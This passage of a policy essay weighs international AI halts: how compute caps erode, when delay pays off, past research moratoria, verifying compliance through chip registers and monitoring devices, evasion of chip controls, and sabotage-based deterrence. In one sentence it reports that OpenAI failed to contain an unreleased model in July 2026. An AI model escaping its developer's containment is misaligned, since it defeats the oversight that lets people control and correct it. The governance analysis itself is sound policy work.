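Better algorithms also weaken a halt, or any fixed compute cap, while it is in force. If the limit stays at 10^24 operations for five years while algorithms improve threefold a year, the largest legal training run at the end will produce a model as capable as one trained with about 2.4 × 10^26 operations today. That is more than twice the reporting threshold in President Biden's order. A cluster of 16 H100s, too small to require registration, could complete the run in two years. States would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually they would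 have to inspect home computers. This is the best argument for the research restrictions in MIRI's draft. Miotti's treaty would lower the limit without restricting research, so it would build up an overhang and become steadily harder to enforce.

States can prevent a jump by raising the limit gradually. If they tripled the permitted training power every six months, they would use up a 7,800-fold overhang in a little over four years, and they could stop whenever a model behaved dangerously. But the agreement would have to hold while every member could see how much it would gain by going faster. Restricting chips and research in advance reduces that temptation.

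Limiting only hardware has the opposite weakness. Sanders's Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), introduced in March, would stop construction until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. Fewer new chips would mean a smaller overhang, but companies could keep training more capable models in their existing data centres.

### When waiting is worth it

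Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of losing everything it could provide, and that each year of delay costs 2% of its total value. If safety research cuts the remaining risk by a quarter each year, the expected value changes as follows:

| Years of waiting | Risk | Value lost to delay | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 15% | 2% | 83.0% |
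| 2 | 11.3% | 4% | 84.8% |
| 3 | 8.4% | 6% | 85.6% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 8% | 85.7% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 10% | 85.3% |

Waiting is worthwhile for four years. Each year removes a quarter of the remaining risk but brings a loss of two percentage points, so another year is worthwhile until the risk falls below 8%. The first year removes five percentage points of risk, while the fifth would remove only about 1.6. If the risk fell by only one percentage point a year, waiting would never be worthwhile, because each year's loss would be twice its gain.

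The speed of safety research therefore matters more than the initial risk. Someone who put the initial risk at 50% instead of 20% would wait seven years instead of four, but if the research were slow enough, waiting would not be worthwhile at all. If each year of the halt also brought a 1% chance that a secret project caused the disaster, waiting would be worthwhile for only two years.

These figures are based on the assumption that a catastrophe would be no worse than never building superintelligence. That understates the case for waiting, because a catastrophe could also destroy what people already have. If it did twice as much harm as never building superintelligence, it would be worth waiting six years.

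In the pessimistic case for a halt of decades, the risk starts at 95% and falls by only 5% of its value each year. If we count a catastrophe as in the table, the best choice is to wait 17 years and then build superintelligence at a risk of about 40%. Few people would accept that, and most who believe in such numbers would rather never build it unless research sped up. A conditional halt allows for both possibilities because it ends when the risk is low enough, not on a fixed date.

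The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a much less patient conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only the interests of people alive today and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. These people have on average about 40 years left without superintelligence, but might live about 1,400 years with it if medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy young adult's. By life expectancy alone, building superintelligence at once would be better than never building it unless the risk of catastrophe exceeded about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

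That figure compares building now with never building, but few supporters of a conditional halt want it to be permanent. Bostrom also models safety progress, and under many assumptions he favours moving quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Researchers would do their safety work once they had the actual system to study, which is a version of the objection about frontier models.

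About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year. If these deaths were the only harm from delay, the calculation in the table would favour waiting seven years instead of four. Waiting would be justified even if the risk fell by only one percentage point a year. Bostrom's concern for people alive today therefore does not by itself rule out a halt of several years, but it is a strong reason against one lasting decades, which most of today's older people would not outlive.

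A more basic reply is that humanity, unlike a dying patient, can continue because new people are born, and a catastrophe would end that. Bostrom made this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which counted all the people who might ever live. By that measure, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The 2026 paper deliberately sets future generations aside, so the two papers do not contradict each other. Giving future generations even modest weight would justify a much longer delay than the 2026 paper recommends. Many people alive today also care whether their grandchildren survive, which a calculation of their own life expectancy leaves out.

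Scher and colleagues argue that states have to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they must control everything it does. Bostrom's pause would come later, just before deployment. It assumes that developers can safely keep and study such a system, but in July 2026 OpenAI failed to contain a model it had not released.

### Earlier scientific moratoria

Scientists have stopped dangerous research before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because they feared creating new germs. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments and still forbade the most dangerous ones, such as cloning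 DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. Governments began relaxing the rules in the late 1970s, after years of work had produced no disaster.

Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept limits voluntarily. It supports that claim, but the moratorium lasted only about seven months. The field was small, public agencies paid for most of the work, and researchers expected to resume soon. Biologists could also make experiments safer by using sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. AI researchers have no equally reliable way to contain a superintelligence.

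A moratorium can last longer than planned. In January 2012, influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. The pause lasted a year because governments needed time to write safety rules. The researchers then resumed work in countries that had finished their rules, while other countries were still writing theirs. If a pause on AI development ended country by country in the same way, the race to develop frontier AI would restart.

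The ban on cloning people has lasted much longer. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries outlawed cloning babies, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. States achieved this without a binding treaty. Negotiations at the United Nations failed because some governments also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration. The ban has held mainly because few people want to break it. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, most people find the idea of cloning a person repellent, and a country gains no power from it. Research on cloned embryos continued and the technique improved, but this did not lead to cloned babies because demand stayed low, whereas demand for more capable AI is very high.

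Limits on editing human embryos did not stop a scientist who wanted to be first. In 2015 an international summit declared it irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. He had needed only a small team and cheap, widely available tools.

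Frontier AI is easier to restrict in that respect, since it still requires thousands of expensive chips. Whether this remains true depends largely on algorithms, and the history of cryptography suggests that those are hard to contain. The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export until 1996, a policy that Scher and colleagues list as a precedent for controlling research. Yet after the programmer Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, copies soon spread around the world. A ban on AI research would have to begin before the forbidden methods were public and work in every country with enough chips to use them.

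## Verifying that others comply

A government that limits its own AI development needs to know that its rivals are doing the same. Under multilateral control, inspectors would have to verify that each model met a standard. Under a single project, they would have to verify that no rival project existed, and under a halt, that nobody was training models above an agreed limit.

### What inspectors would have to show

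Under multilateral control, a developer whose model passed the required tests wants to prove it, and can produce the model, the results and the training records. Inspectors must then check that this evidence is genuine and that the developer is using the model it showed them, which requires close access to the developer's most valuable secrets.

Nobody can produce similar evidence that a single project has no rival, so inspectors have to account for enough of the world's chips that the missing ones could not support a serious competitor. But they need much less detail about each site, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a monopoly to require less invasive monitoring than agreed limits on development. A halt requires the same search for hidden chips and closer inspection of the data centres that stay open, since a site that serves customers could also be training a forbidden model.

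*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors check that developers have truthfully described how they use their chips, that these uses follow the rules, that declared data centres are not used for anything else, and that no large undeclared data centres exist. Verifying common rules for many developers requires all four checks. Anyone who wants to cheat has to defeat only one of them, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest check.

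Rules about how people use a model are the hardest to verify. During a waiting period, for example, a company might be allowed to own a new model and run it for safety tests but not for research. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that inspectors would need evidence about individual tasks to enforce such rules, because knowing how much computing a company had done would not be enough.

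### Finding the chips

The available methods complement one another, because each misses something that another can detect.

| Method | Detects | Misses | Maturity | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Large diversions of new chips | Chips sold earlier, smuggled or rented out | Partly in use | Who owns how many chips |
| Satellite and power data | Large sites | Small or disguised sites, and what any site is computing | In use | Very few |
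| Inspection of data centres | Missing, moved or altered chips | Undeclared sites and most software | Ready, with precedents in arms control | The site's layout and security |
| Devices inside chips | What each chip runs | Chips without the feature | Early versions, probably too weak against a hostile state | Few, if the security holds |
| Devices beside chips | Undeclared work at a declared site | Undeclared sites and small tasks | Prototypes | Few, if only coded records leave the site |
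| Review of training records | False accounts of how a declared model was made | Models that nobody declared | Research | Data, code and weights, unless the review takes place in isolation |
| Resident evaluators | Unsafe practices and unreleased models | What staff hide, and other organisations | Just starting | Nearly everything |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation that an insider knows about | Small, loyal teams | Ready but unproven | Few, if reports cover only violations |

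A register of advanced chips is the usual starting point because few companies make them. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, would first give each chip an identification number, then track changes of ownership with random audits, and later add security features to the chips. Governments may be willing to share such a register. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

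A register has to become more complete as the world builds more chips. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and a secret project would need 100,000, inspectors have to account for more than 99.5% of all chips to rule it out. With 200 million chips, they would have to account for more than 99.95%. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a slowdown agreed between the United States and China, aims to track 98.5%, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). That would leave 300,000 of the 20 million untracked, though many of them would be scattered among owners with no connection to a secret project.

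States can look for hidden sites from the air without anyone's permission. The largest data centres are easy to spot, but 10,000 H100s would draw only about 16 megawatts at New Carlisle's rate, no more than many factories. A state could also build underground, but it would then need specialised contractors, whose employees might talk.

Once a government admits them, inspectors can count chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. MIRI compares this to the visits under START, the treaty that reduced American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. Inspectors can examine a random sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the chips on a register are missing or altered, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). If only 0.1% are missing or altered, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000. The required sample barely depends on the size of the register.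 The owner must not be able to predict which chips inspectors will choose.

### Seeing what the chips do

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs, and later work builds on his proposal. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat random parts of the run to see whether they led to the weights in the snapshots. States would also track chip sales, so that nobody could train a large model on unmonitored chips.

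Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might fake the record of a training run that never took place, and that researchers haven't finished developing tests to detect this. To protect the developer's secrets, inspectors could repeat the training on a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that the inspectors supply and the developer isolates. Only a short answer, such as pass or fail, would leave the cluster.

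Chips with the right security features could also sign a certificate of what they had run, or block anything that had not been approved. This would be the most precise method, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used existing versions of these features in a pilot to test Anthropic's models confidentially. But security researchers have repeatedly broken such features. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. A government might also suspect that a foreign manufacturer had secretly weakened the chips. Replacing 4 million flawed H100s would cost about $120 billion.

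Cankaya would leave the chips unchanged and put simple devices on the cables between machines. Each device would turn the passing data into a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal it. Foreign inspectors would receive only the hashes. Later they would pick some at random, and the owner would have to feed the original data into an isolated computer that repeats the work and checks whether the results match. A developer that had secretly trained a model would have to explain data that didn't fit its declared work.

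Cankaya's target is for such a system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, using parts that already exist. Amodo Design, a company building prototypes for Plan A, reviewed the 17 engineering tasks this approach requires. The paper on *Fides*, an open-source test version of the device, reports that four were active, six had not started and seven were not on track. Close monitoring might also require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

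### Relying on people

Resident evaluators can see things that no device measures, such as whether staff ignore a warning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out what the company's evaluators would track: how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute.

It is hard for evaluators to pass on what they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example. The evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative because it could have helped competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to more than one interpretation. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which might satisfy an American regulator but would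 not satisfy the Chinese government.

Whistleblowers can report an undeclared site that has no inspectors or monitoring devices. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff. If each of 287 people had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. A government could choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so the real chances may be lower. AI agents also reduce the number of people a secret project needs, so whistleblowing becomes less reliable as the danger grows.

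Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors. Without the meetings, a government could stop an employee from contacting anyone. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. National intelligence agencies would keep watching regardless of what the treaty said.

### How fast a compute threshold erodes

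Even perfect enforcement of a compute threshold would become less useful as algorithms improved. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They placed 179 models on one scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, and assumed that capability C depends on training compute F:

C = k · log F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, in which small and large models share a training method, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

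At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26/6^t operations after t years. The requirement will fall below a cap of 10^24 operations after about 2.6 years, when 6^t reaches 100, and will be about 4.6 × 10^23 after three years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years | Time until it falls below 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
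| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.6 years |
| 9-fold | 1.4 × 10^23 | 2.1 years |
| 50-fold | 8 × 10^20 | 1.2 years |

MIRI's draft treaty relies on the threefold rate, and the ninefold rate is the Rosetta Stone estimate for models with the best algorithms of their time. The sixfold estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold, mainly because the Llama families give quite different values of k. A treaty that depended on any one of these rates could fail years earlier than planned.

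Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026 suggest that compute is already a poor guide to capability. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed much of the recent progress to algorithms and expected AI researchers to speed it up. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulation begin at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26. The company gave no yearly rate that could confirm the sixfold estimate, but by its figures a regulator watching only for runs above 10^26 would miss some of the best models.

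In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's statement about its models' training compute really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Plan A, for example, would let companies publish their algorithms on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use them. Another commenter replied that the statement covers most of Anthropic's models but not necessarily the strongest, which may have taken more than 10^26 operations. That makes the news less bad for now, but the same capabilities will take less compute next year.

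### Lower the cap or limit research?

If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, states would have to lower a training cap of 10^24 FLOP to about 1.7 × 10^23 after one year and 2.8 × 10^22 after two to keep the same capabilities out of reach. After 2.6 years the cap would be 10^22 FLOP, the level below which MIRI's draft leaves training unrestricted. By then, its inspectors would have to search the universities and small companies whose clusters are too small to require registration.

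Slowing the improvement of algorithms would keep a compute cap effective for much longer. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would still take more than 10^24 after 25 years. But research is harder to inspect than training. An algorithm can fit on a memory stick, and a small experiment looks much like other computing, so inspectors would depend heavily on interviews and whistleblowers.

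States may not have to restrict every experiment. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his made-up example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If many improvements are like this, a threshold of 10^24 operations would lose its effect more slowly than estimates from the frontier imply. Researchers need large experiments to confirm such improvements, so limiting only those experiments, an option that Baker and colleagues mention, would do much of what a research ban is meant to do. Inspectors could enforce this limit by monitoring chips.

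Limiting capability instead of compute would avoid some of the erosion. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set limits partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any further training. A better algorithm lowers the loss, so the model reaches the limit sooner. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) welcomes shared measures but points out that loss leaves out the skills models gain from reinforcement learning. Inspectors would also need access to the model to check its loss, but not to count chips.

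### Detection time and breakout time

Breakout means leaving an agreement or cheating on it to reach forbidden capabilities first. Inspectors have to detect it early enough for other states to respond before it succeeds. The IAEA plans its inspections on this principle. It aims to detect missing plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, roughly the time a state would need to make a bomb from it. It allows a year for natural uranium, which takes much longer to turn into a bomb.

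The number of hidden chips determines the minimum time a secret training run would take. If 16 H100s need two years to perform 10^24 operations, a run of 10^26 operations would take one H100 3,200 years, but a violator could shorten this by dividing the work among many chips.

| Hidden H100s | Time for 10^26 operations | For the same capability after one year of sixfold progress | After two years |
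|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 years | 6.4 months | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 3.8 months | 19 days | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 12 days | 2 days | 8 hours |

These times cover only the computing, and a real project would also need experiments, further training and time to fix mistakes. Still, suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each month of finding a secret project with 10,000 chips. They would have a 57% chance of finding it during a 3.8-month run, but only 13% if better algorithms had cut the run to 19 days.

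Inspectors who wait for training to begin may therefore be too late. They have a better chance while the cheat is still diverting chips and building a site, which can take many months. The chip register in MIRI's draft is a weak safeguard because countries update it only every 90 days. About 13,000 missing H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations between two updates, so the draft's continuous monitoring of declared sites would have to detect that the chips were missing before the next update.

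A state could also expel the inspectors and openly take over a declared data centre. Everyone would know at once, but the site at New Carlisle could in principle perform 10^26 operations in under two days. That run would produce a model at about today's frontier. Reaching superintelligence would take longer, but nobody knows how much. A halt well below the dangerous level therefore leaves more time to respond than common rules that let many developers approach that level together.

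Monitoring can also produce false alarms. Devices that checked a million tasks a day and wrongly flagged one in a million would raise about one false alarm a day. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if states treated every fault as cheating, but that a cheater could pass off a real violation as a fault if they never did. Baker and colleagues suggest responding first with a request for an explanation, then with a focused investigation, and then with a temporary shutdown of the chips. Each step uses up some of the time before breakout, so the parties would have to agree on deadlines in advance.

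### Whether verification can be good enough

Scher and colleagues believed in late 2025 that their plan was technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states adopted it at once. It relies at first on inspectors with constant physical access to chips, so states wouldn't have to wait for new devices. Since then, better algorithms and research by AI agents have weakened the claim that the plan is sufficient.

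Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little preparation, but that states could probably evade technical verification methods until researchers make substantial progress. Plan A allows one to two years to develop these methods, and assumes that building computing power that nobody can track will not become feasible for about ten years. Amodo Design's review suggests that development will take longer unless more people work on it.

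Emery-Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that some problems in verifying limits on AI may have no technical solution. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack finds workable methods for many kinds of agreement, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Baker and colleagues doubt that states could prevent any fixed capability forever, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They think verification can give societies time to prepare defences before a capability spreads.

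These researchers disagree partly about how much certainty is enough. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, calls perfect verification impossible and asks only that cheating be easy enough to detect, and damaging enough to the cheater, that states prefer to comply. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the plan's authors estimates a 20% risk that a secret project would overtake the agreement's other parties or come close enough to force them to react. The AI Futures Project's team disagreed about such projects while writing the plan, and *Additional research for Plan A* describes their uncertainty as substantial.

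Whether a risk of that size is acceptable depends on how much a government fears losing. In the earlier example with risks of 15% and 20%, a state should hold back if it is at least 16% sure that its rival is doing so. Intelligence agencies and a few inspectors could probably provide that much confidence today. A state that considers defeat as bad as extinction has to be 87% sure, which would probably take several independent verification methods, including some that engineers haven't finished developing.

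Governments can start developing ways to verify compliance before they agree on any limits. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government and industry build a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify, and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign compute without permission. Once the data centre was working, American and Chinese engineers could try to cheat its verification system and see how often they succeeded.

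## Enforcing an agreement

When inspectors or spies find a violation, other states need a response that outweighs what the violator hoped to gain. The response also has to work before breakout, which rules out some of the penalties states use most often.

| Measure | Against a small state | Against a large ally | Against a great power | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Works if the state needs foreign goodwill | Often works | Rarely enough alone | Days to years |
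| Loss of market access | Severe | Costly for both sides | Invites retaliation | Months |
| Denial of chips and chip-making equipment | Severe if it has no chip industry | Severe, unless it controls part of the supply chain | Slows it down | Months to years |
| Wider sanctions | Mixed record | Governments hesitate to impose them | Weak | Years |
| Sabotage | Delays the project | Could wreck the alliance | Delays the project and risks war | Days to months |
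| Force | Can destroy known sites | Barely conceivable | Risks nuclear war | Hours to days |

### Penalties short of attack

Exposing a violation can push even a great power to comply if something else it wants depends on compliance. In 1983 American satellites found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States publicised the violation and later refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union corrected it. The Soviet Union admitted the breach in 1989. A six-year delay was acceptable for a radar, but would be too slow for a secret training run that might take only months.

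Closing markets hurts a small exporter far more than it hurts China. When the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 145% in April 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which American factories need, and both sides retreated within weeks. Wider sanctions have a mixed record even against weaker states. They helped push Iran to accept limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, but North Korea has tested six nuclear bombs despite them. The United States, China and Russia can veto any UN sanctions against themselves.

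An ally can lose protection as well as trade. American pressure made South Korea abandon a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s and Taiwan abandon one in 1988, since both relied on the United States for protection. American pressure failed with Israel, which misled American inspectors in the 1960s and built nuclear weapons.

Between great powers, the most credible penalty for cheating is that the other side stops complying too. In the earlier worked example with risks of 5% and 10%, a state expects 45 from racing alone but −77.5 if its rival races as well. Cheating therefore has a negative expected payoff if the rival has more than about a 37% chance (45/122.5) of finding out in time to join the race on equal terms. This penalty needs no coalition or attack, but it restarts the race. Each side also has to keep enough chips and staff to resume, which makes cheating easier.

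### What chip controls can do

Most plans for enforcing an AI agreement rely on denying chips to violators. The United States has tried to deny advanced chips to China since October 2022 by restricting sales of the chips and of the machines that make them. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so TSMC has to follow them. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship its most advanced lithography machines to China, so Chinese factories make AI chips with older machines, at higher cost and with more defects. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year, when Nvidia was selling millions.

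An embargo works slowly because its target keeps the chips it already has. If the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a country that can't add any will have 40% of its former share after one year and 16% after two. Better algorithms will also make its old chips more useful. A state with 10,000 hidden H100s could finish a forbidden training run before the embargo made much difference. Chip controls are therefore a good way to limit how many states could break an agreement, but a poor way to stop a state that has already started breaking it.

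### How buyers get around them

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track and said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, after Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect its shipments. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating. Whatever it finds, the episode shows a weakness in relying on sellers, who can't force customers to open the boxes where computers often sit for weeks or months before installation. Treaty inspectors would need the legal right to make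 customers open them.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median is more than the 100,000 chips in the earlier example of a secret project.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad without importing any. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) lists remote access and intermediaries in Southeast Asia among lawmakers' main concerns. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close both routes. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.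 They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company.

Computing power counts as significant under the rule if it exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s, which could perform 10^25 operations in about five months. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company might still rent slightly less than that at each of several unconnected sites. Those sites would be poorly suited to one large training run, but the company could run research agents on them effectively.

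Distillation gets around chip controls. A developer asks a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which transfers some of the rival's work at a fraction of the cost. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. American companies can block suspicious accounts, but a model has to give useful answers to be worth selling, and those answers are also good training data. Distillation mostly helps a developer catch up, so it weakens an embargo meant to keep China behind more than it weakens a limit that applies to everyone.

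Making its own chips is China's slowest way around the controls but could be the most lasting. The Chinese government has encouraged this by telling companies to avoid some of the chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Once China can make enough good chips, a threat to withhold American ones will no longer be effective.

### Denying chips while asking for help

Washington announced the remote-access rule shortly before a meeting between President Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping (Wang, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, 2026). The timing may have been a coincidence or a bargaining tactic. Either way, it is awkward to tighten controls on a country whose cooperation an agreement would need.

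Export controls on chips help preserve the American lead and give the United States something to offer in negotiations. But the United States can't threaten to cut off chips that China is already barred from buying, so it would have to restore some access before that threat could deter China from breaking an agreement. The controls also make verification harder because they push Chinese buyers towards smuggled chips, which the owners have strong reasons not to register.

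The United States could combine the two policies by selling chips only to Chinese data centres that admitted inspectors, and stopping deliveries after a violation. An amnesty for smuggled chips would encourage owners to declare them. If the agreement collapsed, China would keep the chips it had already received, so deliveries would have to be small and frequent. The controls are evidently negotiable, since President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue, although that deal did not require inspections.

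### Mutual assured AI malfunction

States might also threaten to damage a violator's AI project directly. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls its version of this threat mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, that no rival would trust it to refrain, and that rivals can observe and damage any project large enough to build superintelligence. Under these assumptions, a rival would attack such a project rather than wait, and a government that expected an attack would not start one.

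A state would escalate in steps, beginning with spying and covert interference in training runs, then moving to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, to missile or drone attacks on data centres. As a last step, it would threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down. To make the system safer, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside them.

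The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that AI sabotage lacks three features of the nuclear case: an attack is unmistakable, its source is usually obvious, and retaliation would almost certainly succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM depends on pre-emption instead of retaliation, so sabotage can ruin a training run even if the saboteur is never identified. This answers the point about attribution, but it also makes MAIM more dangerous than its nuclear model, because a government would have to attack over what a rival might soon be able to do rather than respond to an attack that has happened.

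### Four tests of the threat

To enforce an agreement, a government has to know how far its rival has got with AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because a new algorithm can matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. Spying can also provoke a crisis by itself, because agents sent to monitor a rival's technology could also steal it.

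Mistakes would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that one of a rival's ten large projects has crossed the line, and that spies have a 90% chance of recognising it but a 20% chance of wrongly suspecting each harmless one. On average they will flag 0.9 projects that have crossed the line and 1.8 that haven't, so two-thirds of the suspected targets will be harmless. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections under their plan would improve visibility. That is fair, but the inspections require the rival's consent.

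**Red lines.** Hendrycks and Khoja would set the red line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. David Abecassis, who helped draft MIRI's treaty, objects in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that companies approach this point gradually, so no single step seems to justify an attack. The rapid growth of agent labour at OpenAI in 2026 supports his objection, because it is hard to say when during that growth a foreign government should have intervened.

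Hendrycks and Khoja expect the final stretch to last months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that a vague line can still deter. American generals have never specified which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested them. But everyone notices a blackout immediately, whereas the automation of research inside a company can advance by a few percentage points a month.

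**Dispersed data centres.** Sabotage may not stop a project for long. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they could resume from one made before the attack. According to Abecassis, the Stuxnet computer worm probably hit only 11% of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached. Missiles would do more damage, but chip suppliers could replace even the largest site's computing power in about a month. Rebuilding the site would take longer, so a developer would probably move the work elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney add that states could bury data centres or spread training across many of them.

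Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's largest sites are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, and that an attacker could also block the supply of chips. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* suggested that states could agree to keep their computing power concentrated and not harden it against attack. States would hardly choose to stay vulnerable in this way without an agreement.

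A threat of sabotage is weak if the only consequence is that the project fails, because a state that gives up its project loses it too. Suppose the state that expects 45 from racing alone would lose 10 if its project failed. The threat deters it only if the sabotage has more than an 82% chance of succeeding (45/55). If the attacker would also do 100 worth of damage to other things the state values, a chance above 29% is enough (45/155). A government that doubts its ability to stop a project will therefore be tempted to threaten cities, power grids or armies, which makes any mistake far more harmful.

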